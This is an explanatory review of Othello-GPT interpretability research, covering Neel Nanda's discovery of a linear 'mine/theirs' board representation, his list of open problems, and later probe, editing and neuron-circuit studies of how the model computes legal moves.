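# Neel Nanda's open problems in Othello-GPT and the work that followed

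## The linear board representation and the questions Nanda listed

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules, and found that its activations encoded which disc stood on which square. That made it appealing for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a network runs by studying its weights and activations. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as the best-known evidence that such networks build a model of the world that produces their data.

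In March 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the model's encoding of the board was much simpler than Li and colleagues had believed. The core work took him about 20 hours. He also published a long list of questions it left open, with advice for anyone who wanted to work on one.

### The game and the network

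Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, each move must flank one or more opposing discs, which means they lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. Every flanked disc flips. A player who cannot flip any discs misses the turn.

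The Federation's sample game shows why the board is hard to track, because D3 changes colour on each of the first two moves although neither player places a disc there. In the notation Nanda uses (letters A to H, digits 0 to 7), Black opens at C3, which traps the white disc on D3 against the black disc on E3, so D3 turns black. White answers at C2, which traps D3 along the diagonal to E4, so D3 turns white again.

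Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, though a tiny one: *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives its size as 25 million parameters. Each move counts as one word. An embedding table turns the move into a vector of 512 numbers, the start of that move's residual stream, and eight layers then add to this vector one after another. A layer has two parts. Its eight attention heads copy information from the streams of earlier moves into the current one. Its MLP, a feed-forward block of 2,048 neurons, then processes each move's stream separately. In symbols, for layer *l*,

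$$x_{mid} = x_l + \sum_h \mathrm{Att}_h(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = x_{mid} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_{mid})$$

A step called LayerNorm rescales the stream to a standard size before each part. At the end, a single linear map called the unembedding converts the stream into a score (logit) for every possible next move.

Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to make legal moves rather than good ones. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain the low error rate, because it was still only 0.02% on ordinary games when they removed all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data.

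### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and learns to predict some property, here whether a given square is black, white or blank. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one direction in the 512-dimensional activation space for each state and picks the state whose direction best matches the current activation.

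The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong. Always guessing "blank" is wrong 47% of the time, because 47% of squares hold a disc, so a probe that identified every blank square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The best linear probe did only slightly better than that, so the linear probes had picked up very little about colour. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong, compared with 26.2% on an untrained copy of the network.

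A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the team also edited the model's internal representation of the board. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state, continued the model's computation, and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of mistaken moves per position fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), compares the model to a crow that calls out legal moves from outside a window. The crow keeps a grid of seeds on the sill and calls different moves when someone rearranges them.

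The edits were strong evidence of something real, but it was odd that the linear probes had failed. A non-linear probe can do some of the computation itself. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that it might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board on its own. Nanda was worried for a different reason. He leaned towards the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store each feature (a property of the input) as a direction in activation space. If Othello-GPT stored its board in some other form, much of his field's toolkit would rest on a mistake. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, had expected a truly non-linear one.

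Olah was right. Nanda noticed neurons that fired on every other move, and one of them, L5N1393 (neuron 1393 of layer 5), responded to a white-black pattern on some moves and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on the others. The model plays both sides, and it stores each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move. Suppose one direction carries the state of a square, with +1 for mine and −1 for theirs. Take a disc that nobody flips for four moves:

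| After move | About to move | A black disc is | Code if black | Code if white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Black | mine | +1 | −1 |
| 21 | White | theirs | −1 | +1 |
| 22 | Black | mine | +1 | −1 |
| 23 | White | theirs | −1 | +1 |

A probe for "black" has to give the same answer in all four rows, but the number it reads changes sign every time. Telling the probe whose turn it is does not help, so long as the probe is linear. Write *s* for the code and let *p* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when *s* = *p*. Any linear score *as* + *bp* + *c* averages *c* over the two black cases and also *c* over the two white cases, so no threshold can separate them. One hidden layer is enough, though. With ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero,

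$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+p-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-p-1)$$

equals 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda guessed that the original non-linear probes had learned something of this kind.

Nanda trained two rough probes on the residual stream after layer 6, one on positions with Black to move and one on positions with White to move, skipping the first and last five moves of each game. Both were close to perfect, and each was nearly the negative of the other, as expected from the table. To edit the board, he reversed the sign of the stream's coordinate along one square's mine/theirs direction after layer 4 and multiplied it by a scaling factor. The predicted moves mostly changed to fit the new board. But the scaling factor needed tuning, one example worked properly only when he edited after layer 3, and he checked only a handful of cases, with no benchmark. He called this the weakest part of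 the investigation.

The probe result has held up well. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on all moves with the new labels and reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75% for black/white labels. Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve because many discs never flip. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probe with a baseline that assumes no disc ever changes colour, and found that the linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Mitchell had not been impressed by the non-linear probes, but she changed her mind after the linear result, and after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it.

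### Why work on a board game at all

Nanda was mainly interested in language models, and he thought he had to argue that a network playing random legal Othello moves was relevant to them. He named four problems holding back interpretability research in early 2023. Researchers lacked good concepts for how transformers compute. They lacked techniques, and practice in using them. They understood very little about MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. And they didn't know whether methods that worked on small models would scale to large ones. He thought Othello-GPT might help with the first three problems but not the fourth. Scale worried him less because he was more afraid that the field would never properly understand a four-layer model.

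Toy models are fun to study, so researchers risk spending time on ones that reveal little about language models. Nanda thought his own earlier work on grokking, where a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data, had little relevance to language models. One way to reduce this risk is to start from a specific question about language models and choose a toy model that suits it. The other is to find a toy model that resembles language models well enough in general and then try hard to understand it. Nanda took the second approach with Othello-GPT. He thought the principles behind its circuits might carry over to language models, though he did not expect the Othello circuits themselves to appear in GPT-3, and he acknowledged that the approach could fail.

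Nanda listed several ways Othello-GPT differs from a language model. Othello has 60 possible moves and a strict line between right and wrong answers, while language is continuous and messy. The current board contains everything relevant about the game so far, and no text has such a summary. Othello-GPT is also probably bigger than its task requires, whereas language models are always too small for theirs. But like them, it is a transformer that predicts the next token, and its task is awkward for a transformer in an instructive way. A programmer would update the board move by move, but a transformer has to work out the board at every move in parallel, in a fixed number of layers. Nanda did not know how it managed this.

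Nanda also said explicitly that the agenda was not about whether language models have world models. In his view, Li and colleagues had shown that next-token prediction can produce a world model, which left little more to say about whether it is possible. Whether it happens in practice has to be studied in actual language models. Othello-GPT has an unusually strong incentive to model the board, because the board is all it needs, and it uses roughly 128 of its 512 dimensions to do so. A chatbot playing chess can get by with simpler methods, such as looking up where a piece last moved.

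### Modular circuits

The first group of questions is about what Nanda called modular circuits. A modular circuit starts or ends at an intermediate activation that researchers can already interpret, much as a function takes in or returns a variable. Earlier work on transformers had mostly traced end-to-end circuits, which run from the input tokens to the output, and he compared that to reading a program as one huge block of code. In Othello-GPT, the board state is an obvious place for a modular circuit to start or end, because early layers compute it, later layers use it, and the probe shows where it is represented.

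Linearity makes the tracing easy to begin. The residual stream is a sum of everything the embedding, heads and MLPs have written, so its projection onto a probe direction *d* splits into one term per component:

$$d \cdot x = d \cdot x_0 + \sum_i d \cdot (\text{output of component } i)$$

Nanda wanted to know how the model computes whether a square is "blank", "mine" or "theirs", and how later circuits turn the board into moves. "Blank" should be easy, since a square is blank if and only if nobody has played there (the four centre squares are never blank). But a head that spreads its attention evenly over *n* moves gives each a weight of 1/*n*, so the signal fades as the game goes on, and he wondered whether the first MLP layer restores it to a constant size. "Mine" and "theirs" are much harder. In one example, the MLP outputs had a strong effect only on the stripe of squares that the opponent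 had just captured. From this one position, he guessed that MLPs compute captures and attention adds them up.

The conceptual problem is how to find the direction the model itself uses. A probe learns whatever predicts the label, including features that are only correlated with it. Nanda ran into this while drafting the post. He had a plot of layer 4 neurons that all seemed to compute that some square was blank, which made no sense because the model should have computed that several layers earlier. A high logit for a square is good evidence that the square is blank, and the layer 6 probe had partly learned to detect the upcoming logits. He had also built his blank direction by subtracting the average of the other two, and asked for a more principled method.

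### Neurons and superposition

The second family of questions is about MLP neurons. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* had supported this explanation with very small artificial networks, but Nanda knew of no proper test in a real one.

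It was not certain that Othello-GPT would need superposition. It has 16,384 neurons writing into 512 dimensions, and the board alone takes up about a quarter of those, which points towards crowding. But perhaps few of the neurons do anything useful. His questions were:

- Do important features, such as whose turn it is, get a dimension of the residual stream to themselves, or do they overlap with others?
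- Are the neurons that matter most monosemantic?
- Do unrelated features share a neuron, as the toy models predict?
- Do features line up with neurons at all? If not, does each involve about five neurons, or does it spread over the whole layer?
- Does computing any single feature take more than one neuron?
- Do overlapping features settle into regular geometric arrangements, and does the model have circuits that clean up the interference between them?
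- Could someone who knew which features share a neuron construct a game that fools the model?

Researchers can test whether a neuron represents a suspected feature by plotting its activations over many games, split by whether the feature is present. This requires code that detects the feature automatically, which is painful to write for language but takes only a few lines for an Othello board. Nanda's general advice was to pick interesting neurons and study them closely, without any larger purpose.

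### The laboratory

The third family is a brainstorm about the many things inside transformers that confused Nanda. He hoped that Othello-GPT could at least provide existence proofs. Showing that something is absent is harder, because a researcher who doesn't find it may not have looked hard enough.

- Does the model manage its memory by erasing features it no longer needs? Neurons whose output points against their input would be the place to start. Or does the stream simply grow, so that LayerNorm shrinks whatever is old?
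- Are heads and neurons the right units to study, as opposed to whole layers or combinations of heads?
- Do components form tight private circuits, or do they write to shared subspaces that many others read?
- Does one head do different jobs in different contexts? Are there backup heads, which take over when a researcher ablates (switches off) an earlier head, and do the backups have backups?
- Does LayerNorm do useful computation, or could a constant replace it?
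- Is there more evidence for or against linear features, are their directions orthogonal, and do single coordinates of the residual stream mean anything?
- Do most circuits pass through only a few of the 16 attention and MLP blocks? When several neurons compute a feature together, do they sit in the same layer?
- Could anyone reverse-engineer the whole model, or is there a long tail of half-formed features too messy to interpret?

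The last question is relevant to AI safety because some safety plans depend on listing every feature in a model and checking for dangerous ones. Othello-GPT is small enough to test that approach with few resources.

### Starter projects and repairs

Nanda suggested some easier projects for newcomers. He had tried none of them and expected at least one to be "actually cursed". Three were to work out how the model registers that the square of the current move is no longer blank, how it computes that a particular square such as B3 is blank, and what happens, layer by layer, to the colour of a centre square that flips many times. Another was to take the mine/theirs direction for a square such as D7, find neurons whose input weights match it, guess their function and check the guess against the positions that activate them most, then do the same for blank. The last project used the position embeddings,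 the vectors that mark where a move falls in the game. Subtracting the odd-move average from the even-move average should give an "I am playing white" direction, and the project was to find out whether that direction has its own dimension.

He also listed the shortcuts he had taken. The probe needed to be retrained on both players' moves and tested to see which layer works best, whether leaving out the opening and closing moves matters, and whether forcing the directions to be orthogonal helps. The edits needed to be tested on the systematic benchmark that Li and colleagues had used, perhaps with a fixed edit size instead of a rescaled coordinate.

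The largest change Nanda recommended was to train a new model without dropout, possibly with fewer layers or a different width. Li and colleagues had used dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training and so encourages a network to store information redundantly. Nanda expected this to make representations messier and to produce backup circuits, which would confound experiments that switch off parts of the model. He mentioned that someone had already started training a new model.

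## Probe and intervention studies: how the board is represented

Nanda fixed many of the problems with his probes and edits in work with Andrew Lee, who ran the experiments, and Martin Wattenberg. They used the same weights, which Li and colleagues had released, and trained a linear probe for each layer on every move by both players. On 1,000 unseen games, the probes' accuracy rose with depth up to the seventh of the eight layers.

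| Residual stream after layer | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares read correctly as mine, theirs or blank (%) | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Squares flipped by the last move, F1 score (%) | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

To edit a square, they added the probe's direction for the new state to the residual stream at every layer:

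$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the direction for mine, theirs or blank on that square, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. Nanda had suggested this fixed edit in place of rescaling a coordinate. They tested it on Li and colleagues' benchmark of 1,000 positions. The benchmark takes the model's top *N* predictions, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counts as mistakes any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. Changing a disc's colour left 0.10 mistakes per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' gradient descent. Erasing a disc, which the original benchmark had not covered, left 0.02 mistakes, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

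Editing only a few layers was not enough. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information from earlier layers about the unedited board, or that the model may compensate for the edit, as language models sometimes do.

The second row of the table comes from a new probe that detects whether the last move flipped a given square. Most squares don't flip on any one move, so a probe that always output "no" would have high accuracy without detecting any flips. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining the share of real flips the probe finds with the share of its positive outputs that are correct. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one square should make the model predict moves as if that disc had kept its old colour, and it mostly did, with mistakes falling from 1.69 to 0.49. The result surprised Nanda and colleagues because this list of flips is exactly what a program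 would need to update the board move by move, and Othello-GPT can't work that way.

They also found that from about move 30, the model's top predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe first read the whole board correctly. This happened more often as the game went on, and it still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be right. As the board fills up, any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule might be enough to find one. Yet editing the model's representation of the board after move 30 still worked, with an average of 0.11 mistakes compared with 1.99 without the edit. The model may therefore have more than one way to find a legal move.

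### Overwriting the whole board

The benchmark changes one disc at a time. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a new model of the same design on 5 million random games and tried larger edits. In one example, an edit after only the fourth layer flipped two discs and gave almost perfect predictions for the new board, although Nanda and colleagues' averages suggest that single-layer edits are usually less reliable.

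In another example, flipping the corner disc A0 should not have changed the legal moves, but the edit also flipped its diagonal neighbour B1, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlap. The model then gave a low probability to B3, which was legal. Baldwin found that directions for adjacent squares are generally more similar than those for distant ones. The model itself may store neighbouring squares in overlapping directions, or the probe may have learned to use one square as weak evidence about the next, much as Nanda's probe for blank squares had partly learned to detect the upcoming logits.

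Baldwin avoided the problem by replacing the whole board at once. The probe is a matrix that turns 512 numbers into 192 scores, so its pseudo-inverse (the closest thing to an inverse for a non-square matrix) turns a chosen set of scores back into 512 numbers. Baldwin applied it to the scores for a board from a different game and overwrote the entire residual stream with the result, erasing anything the stream held besides the board. The model still largely separated legal moves from illegal ones.

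Across roughly 28,000 edits to the model's board representation, the model put the least probability on illegal moves when the edits came after the fourth and fifth layers, even though the probe was most accurate after the sixth. The remaining layers mostly restored the true board from the move list if an edit came too early, while an edit that came too late destroyed work the model had already done on the next move. Midway through the model, the board seems to be most of the information the later layers need.

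One of Nanda's starter projects was to find an "I am playing white" direction. Baldwin's probe for the next player's colour was more than 99% accurate, and its directions for black and white were nearly exact opposites. Adding one of these directions early in the network made later layers rebuild the board from the other player's perspective, though imperfectly. In one example, the model's predictions included two illegal moves. So the mine/theirs board depends on a signal for whose turn it is. Baldwin did not test whether that signal has a dimension to itself.

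### Smaller and retrained models

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained models with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads. Probe accuracies for their full-size model were within 0.1 percentage points of Nanda and colleagues' at every layer. The smallest model, with one layer and one head, still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the larger models.

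To test whether a model used its internal representation of the board, researchers took two possible next moves in the same game. They edited the activations after one move until the probe decoded the board that the other move would have produced, then checked whether the model's predictions changed to match. The one-layer model's predictions did not. A model with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-size model.

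The failed edits in the one-layer model are weak evidence that it doesn't use its board representation. Little follows the only layer except the linear unembedding, so the model has no computation left to work out the legal moves on an edited board. The same edits also failed in the last two layers of the eight-layer model, which clearly uses its board representation in earlier layers. The four-layer result is more useful because it shows that a much smaller network can both compute the board and use it to predict moves.

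Models trained on variants of Othello also represent the board linearly. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer models on ordinary Othello and on variants, including one where the mover deletes flanked discs instead of flipping them. Linear probes for mine, theirs and blank worked in each game. When they trained one model on two games, they could edit its board representation in one game using probe directions learned from the other, almost as well as with directions learned from the same game.

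In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and looked for linear maps that align one model's internal representations with another's. They report alignment accuracy of up to 99% without paired examples, which is evidence that different models learn similar representations of the game.

Nanda most wanted a full-size model retrained without dropout, but none seems to have been published. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) left out dropout, on the belief that it made the network more redundant. But the paper's model has only six layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 1.2 million parameters, compared with 25 million in the original. Because both size and dropout changed, the model can't show whether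 dropout is why the original resists edits to a single layer.

### Square vectors and colour vectors

A linear probe for the board is a list of 192 directions, three for each of 64 squares. Nothing in the list connects "C0 is mine" with "C0 is theirs", which concern the same square, or with "F5 is mine", which concerns the same colour. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for such connections using an idea the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published in 1990. Give each square *s* a vector $r_s$ and each state *c* a vector $f_c$ (they call the states colours, and count blank as one). A single matrix can then hold the whole board:

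$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^\top$$

where $y(s)$ is the state of square *s*. Multiplying by a square's vector retrieves what is on it. If the square vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles, every other term vanishes and $r_s^\top B$ is exactly $f_{y(s)}^\top$.

Their probe learns the square vectors, the colour vectors and a linear map *M* that turns the residual stream *h* into the binding matrix, $B = M(h)$. Its score for state *c* on square *s* is

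$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c$$

and the highest of the three scores wins. With 52 numbers in each square vector and 2 in each colour vector, the probe reads about 99% of squares correctly. It has

$$64 \times 52 + 3 \times 2 + 52 \times 2 \times 512 = 56{,}582$$

parameters, compared with 192 × 512 = 98,304 for the linear probe.

Most of that saving is possible because adding the same number to all three scores for a square doesn't change the probe's prediction. Two directions per square are therefore always enough, which alone would cut the linear probe to 65,536 parameters. The reduction from 64 dimensions for the squares to 52 is more interesting, because 64 vectors can't all be at right angles in 52 dimensions. Some of them must overlap, which is superposition. Lee and colleagues point out that with the full 64 dimensions, their probe is just the linear probe written in a different form.

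To check whether any compression would have done as well, they approximated the linear probe with a simpler matrix, using singular value decomposition. With the same number of parameters as the new probe, the compressed probe got only 85% of squares right, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. The test somewhat favours the new probe, because they trained it at its reduced size but compressed the linear probe only after training. At equal parameter counts, the new probe also extracts 104 numbers from the residual stream, while the compressed one extracts 80.

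To edit a square, they replaced its old colour vector with the new one inside *B*, mapped the change back to the residual stream with the pseudo-inverse of *M*, and added it at every layer. Mistakes fell almost to zero on 1,000 test positions, even when they changed several squares at once. But ordinary linear directions did about as well, and both methods relied on a separate search over edit strengths for each position. The edits show that the new probe has found directions the model uses, but they give no reason to prefer it to the ordinary linear probe.

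The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. About 60% of a square vector's nearest neighbours belong to squares that are adjacent on the board, although the probe's setup doesn't specify which squares are adjacent. Some of this could come from patterns in the games, so Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on artificial activations made by adding up a random vector for each square and its state. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were for Othello-GPT's activations, compared with 24% for the artificial ones.

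This is consistent with Nanda's view that the features are linear. Every score is still a linear function of the residual stream, and multiplying out the new probe's parts gives nearly the same directions as a separately trained linear probe. The 192 linear directions may just be less independent of one another than they appear when listed separately.

Baldwin could not tell whether the overlap between neighbouring squares' directions came from the model or the probe. The artificial control suggests that both contribute, so forcing the directions to be orthogonal, as Nanda had considered, might remove some real structure. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT computes with square and colour vectors, and they leave the connection to its mechanisms for future work.

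### What a probe score can show

Baldwin gives an example of how a high probe score can mislead. In a modified set of games, each player favoured one corner of the board and chose the legal move closest to it 80% of the time. A probe on a model trained on these games identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. But a probe on the original model, which had never been trained on such games, reached 93%, presumably because a player's discs pile up in the favoured corner, so the board position alone usually reveals which corner it is. Baldwin's edits to the model's representation of the preference also disturbed its representation of the board, and never fully reversed its choice of moves.

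For the board itself, the baseline in *How High Is 0.6?*, which ignores flips, draws on who placed each disc and how long ago. A probe's score is the share of the remaining gap it closes:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{1 - \text{baseline accuracy}}$$

The baseline gets about 80% of squares right. The linear black/white probe gets only 74%, so *U*, the share of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy that a probe closes, is −0.30. Its score is therefore no evidence that the model tracks flips. A non-linear black/white probe closes 45% of the gap, and the linear mine/theirs probe closes 92%. The 45% is probably too low, because this non-linear probe had less training data than Li and colleagues' version, which reached 98.3% accuracy and would close about 91% of the same gap.

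The baseline also affects how to read the first column of the table at the start of this section. The 90.9% accuracy after one layer closes only about half the gap from the baseline, so the board is less complete than that figure implies, and later layers still have to do much of the flip tracking. The same caution applies to the board in Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer model.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Othello-GPT without probes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They argue that a model can predict legal moves very well and still represent the board poorly, because very different positions often allow the same next move. They took pairs of move sequences that lead to the same board and sampled 30 continuations from the model after one sequence. The model passed only if it also gave every move in those continuations more than a 1% probability after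 the other sequence. Othello-GPT scored 0.98 out of 1, while a second model that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games scored 0.00.

Vafa and colleagues then had both models play out games, but sometimes replaced the chosen move with a random legal one. When they replaced 10% of moves, 97% of Othello-GPT's games remained legal throughout, compared with 5% of the championship model's.

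The first test is rather strict for the championship model. It learned to predict skilled players' moves, so a probability below 1% is reasonable for a legal but bad move. The second test is fairer because the model only has to choose a legal move, and it still failed. The cause is less clear, because Li and colleagues trained the championship model on about 140,000 games and Othello-GPT on 20 million. The difference could come from the amount of data as well as from the way people play.

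## Neuron and circuit studies: how the board is computed and used

Probes show where Othello-GPT stores the board. They don't show which attention heads and neurons compute it, or how later neurons turn it into legal moves. Nanda made a start on this with a single neuron, L5N1393. (In names like this, layers, heads and neurons all count from 0, so L5N1393 sits in the sixth of the eight layers.)

### Nanda's unfinished neuron

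A neuron has 512 input weights, one for each number in the residual stream, and it fires when the stream points in roughly the same direction as those weights. Nanda compared the weights with the probe's directions to find which squares matter to the neuron. The weights of L5N1393 matched the directions for "C0 is blank", "D1 is theirs" and "E2 is mine". These three squares lie on a diagonal, so C0 is a legal move when all three conditions hold, because a disc there would trap D1 against E2. The probe directions accounted for 64% of the input weights, so something else may also affect the neuron.

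Nanda then ran the model on 50 games and looked at the moves where L5N1393 was most active. In all of them, D1 was theirs and E2 was mine. The neuron strongly raised the score of C0, as expected, but it also slightly raised the score of D1, which is odd because D1 is already occupied whenever the pattern is present.

Nanda also made a spectrum plot, which compares the neuron's activations with and without the suspected diagonal pattern. Almost all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, but many other positions with the pattern had negative activations, so he guessed that the neuron responds to some narrower version of it. His next steps would have been to compare the pattern positions with the highest and lowest activations, and then to ablate the neuron. Nobody seems to have published the rest of this analysis.

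The extra score for D1 may be a side effect of overlapping output directions. Wong (2025), in *Othello GPT 0*, trained a 6-million-parameter transformer on a 6×6 version of the game and found a similar neuron, which fires when F1 is blank, F2 is theirs and F3 is mine, and raises the score of F1. In that model, the unembedding direction for a move overlaps with the directions for board states that tend to accompany the move. A neuron that raises the score of F1 therefore also writes slightly in the directions for "E2 is theirs" and "D3 is mine", which form a different line that would make F1 legal. If the output directions for neighbouring moves overlap in Othello-GPT too, a neuron that promotes C0 would also slightly raise the score of D1.

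### How the model finds blank squares

To keep track of blank squares, the model only has to pass each move on to later positions. Nanda and colleagues looked for this in the first layer's weights. An attention head copies information from earlier moves through two fixed matrices, *V* and *O*, so what head *h* can pass on about the square of a move *m* is

$$\mathrm{PLAYED}_h(m) = \mathrm{Emb}(m)\,V_h\,O_h$$

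where Emb(*m*) is the move's embedding. If the heads use this to mark squares as occupied, it should point away from the probe's blank direction for the same square. It did: Nanda and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of −0.862 over the 60 playable squares, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. Their probe separated blank from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% just after it.

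Nanda had wondered whether the first MLP layer has to restore a signal that fades as attention spreads over more moves. The 98.9% figure was measured before that MLP, so the signal is already readable at that point, though the MLP might still strengthen it.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues traced the mechanism in more detail in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024). They did this work in a training programme where Nanda mentored researchers. Their working note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* starts with the square B3 in one game and finds different mechanisms for the latest move and for earlier ones.

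The embedding already identifies the square of the latest move, but the first MLP layer also has a "move detector" neuron for each of the 60 playable squares. L0N1442, for example, fires only when someone has just played B3, and writes "B3 is not blank" into the residual stream. These neurons get their input almost entirely from the embedding. It is unclear why the model needs them, since the embedding could point along the "not blank" direction itself. The note suggests that the model has spare capacity and stores the information twice.

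Attention heads in layer 0 mark the squares played on earlier moves. Head 2 mostly attends one move back and marks that square as occupied, and head 3 does the same for two moves back. Heads 0 and 7 attend to all moves an odd number of steps back, and head 6 to those an even number of steps back, which would cover the rest of the game. Lin and colleagues checked only the one-move and two-move cases directly, but their account fits an experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who took 4,569 partial games containing the move A4, replaced it with another move and measured how each head's output changed. When the heads are numbered from 0 in both studies, heads 0, 2 and 7 respond to one player's moves and heads 3 and 6 to the other's in both.

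Wong's 6×6 model can also identify blank squares almost perfectly after its first attention layer. In *Othello GPT 1* (2025), Wong found a head two layers later that seems to recompute whether one square, D4, is blank. If someone has played at D4, the head attends to that move and writes "D4 is not blank". Otherwise it attends to the first move of the game and writes "D4 is blank". The direction that encodes whether D4 is blank accounts for more than half the variance in the head's output. Wong could not explain why a whole head would recompute something the model had already computed, and did not ablate the head to test whether the model depends on it.

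### A rule for mine and theirs

Working out who owns a disc is much harder, because ownership can change many times. Lin and colleagues looked for a case where the probe's output changed between layers, and found one after the sixth move of a game. The probe gave the disc on C4 about equal chances of being "mine" or "theirs" after layer 0, then correctly classified it as "theirs" after layer 1.

They then split the layer 1 reading by component. Along the "C4 is mine" direction, the stream entering the layer contributed −0.07, attention +0.19 and the MLP −0.77. A handful of neurons produced most of the MLP's contribution, and L1N421 contributed the most. L1N421 pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It fires when the last move was A4, partly because the layer 0 move detector for A4 activates it.

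This rule is a reasonable guess about captures, because the opponent has just played A4, at the edge of the board, and may well have flipped discs in the line running inwards from it. But the move might instead have captured discs along the edge or a diagonal. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the working note on this rule, compares the neuron's behaviour with the true board in 50 games.

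| B4 and C4 after the opponent plays A4 | Games | L1N421 | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both theirs | 37 | Fires | Pushes them the right way |
| At least one mine | 7 | Fires | Pushes at least one the wrong way |
| At least one blank | 6 | Stays silent | None |

The neuron therefore fires when A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are both occupied, which isn't quite enough to establish a capture. In the seven games where it misfired, the model usually reached the right answer later, sometimes not until layer 4.

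The note also explains how a blank B4 keeps L1N421 from firing. Another neuron, L0N377, fires when A4 is played while B4 is still blank, and inhibits L1N421. If B4 was played earlier, heads 1, 4 and 5 of layer 0 carry a strong negative signal from that move, which stops L0N377 from firing, so L1N421 can fire. The note does not trace the mechanism for a blank C4.

This is one of the most complete circuits found in Othello-GPT, but it covers very little. L1N421 supplied about 37% of the change in the reading for C4, and about 60% of its activation came from the A4 signal, so the rule explains roughly 22% of one change on one square. Two more neurons that push squares in the same line towards "theirs" supplied much of the rest.

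Lin and colleagues also applied the probe after every layer in many games, and found that its readings for individual squares often went up and down through layers 0 to 4 before settling. This would be expected if the model added together the results of many imperfect rules, though other mechanisms could also produce it.

### From the board to legal moves

Neurons in later layers are easier to understand. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each a line from a blank square through one or more "theirs" squares to a "mine" square. They looked for neurons that fire exactly when the board contains at least one pattern from a group that all make the same move legal. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons matched a group with an F1 score above 0.99.

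In layers 4 to 6, these neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% with a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to neurons for a single move. The real coverage is probably higher, because the total of 1,036 patterns counts every line on an 8×8 board, including 76 that start from the four centre squares. Those squares are never blank, so only 960 of the patterns can occur. Out of 960, the two percentages become about 81% and 98%.

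This is good evidence that many neurons have one interpretable role, but whether a neuron is "monosemantic" depends on what counts as one feature. A neuron that fires for three different lines leading to G1 could represent one feature, "G1 is legal", or three features that share a neuron. The test also classifies a neuron as on or off, so it could miss a second, weaker role. The to-do list for *OthelloScope*, a 2023 website with a page for every MLP neuron, includes finding a good way to tell monosemantic neurons from polysemantic ones.

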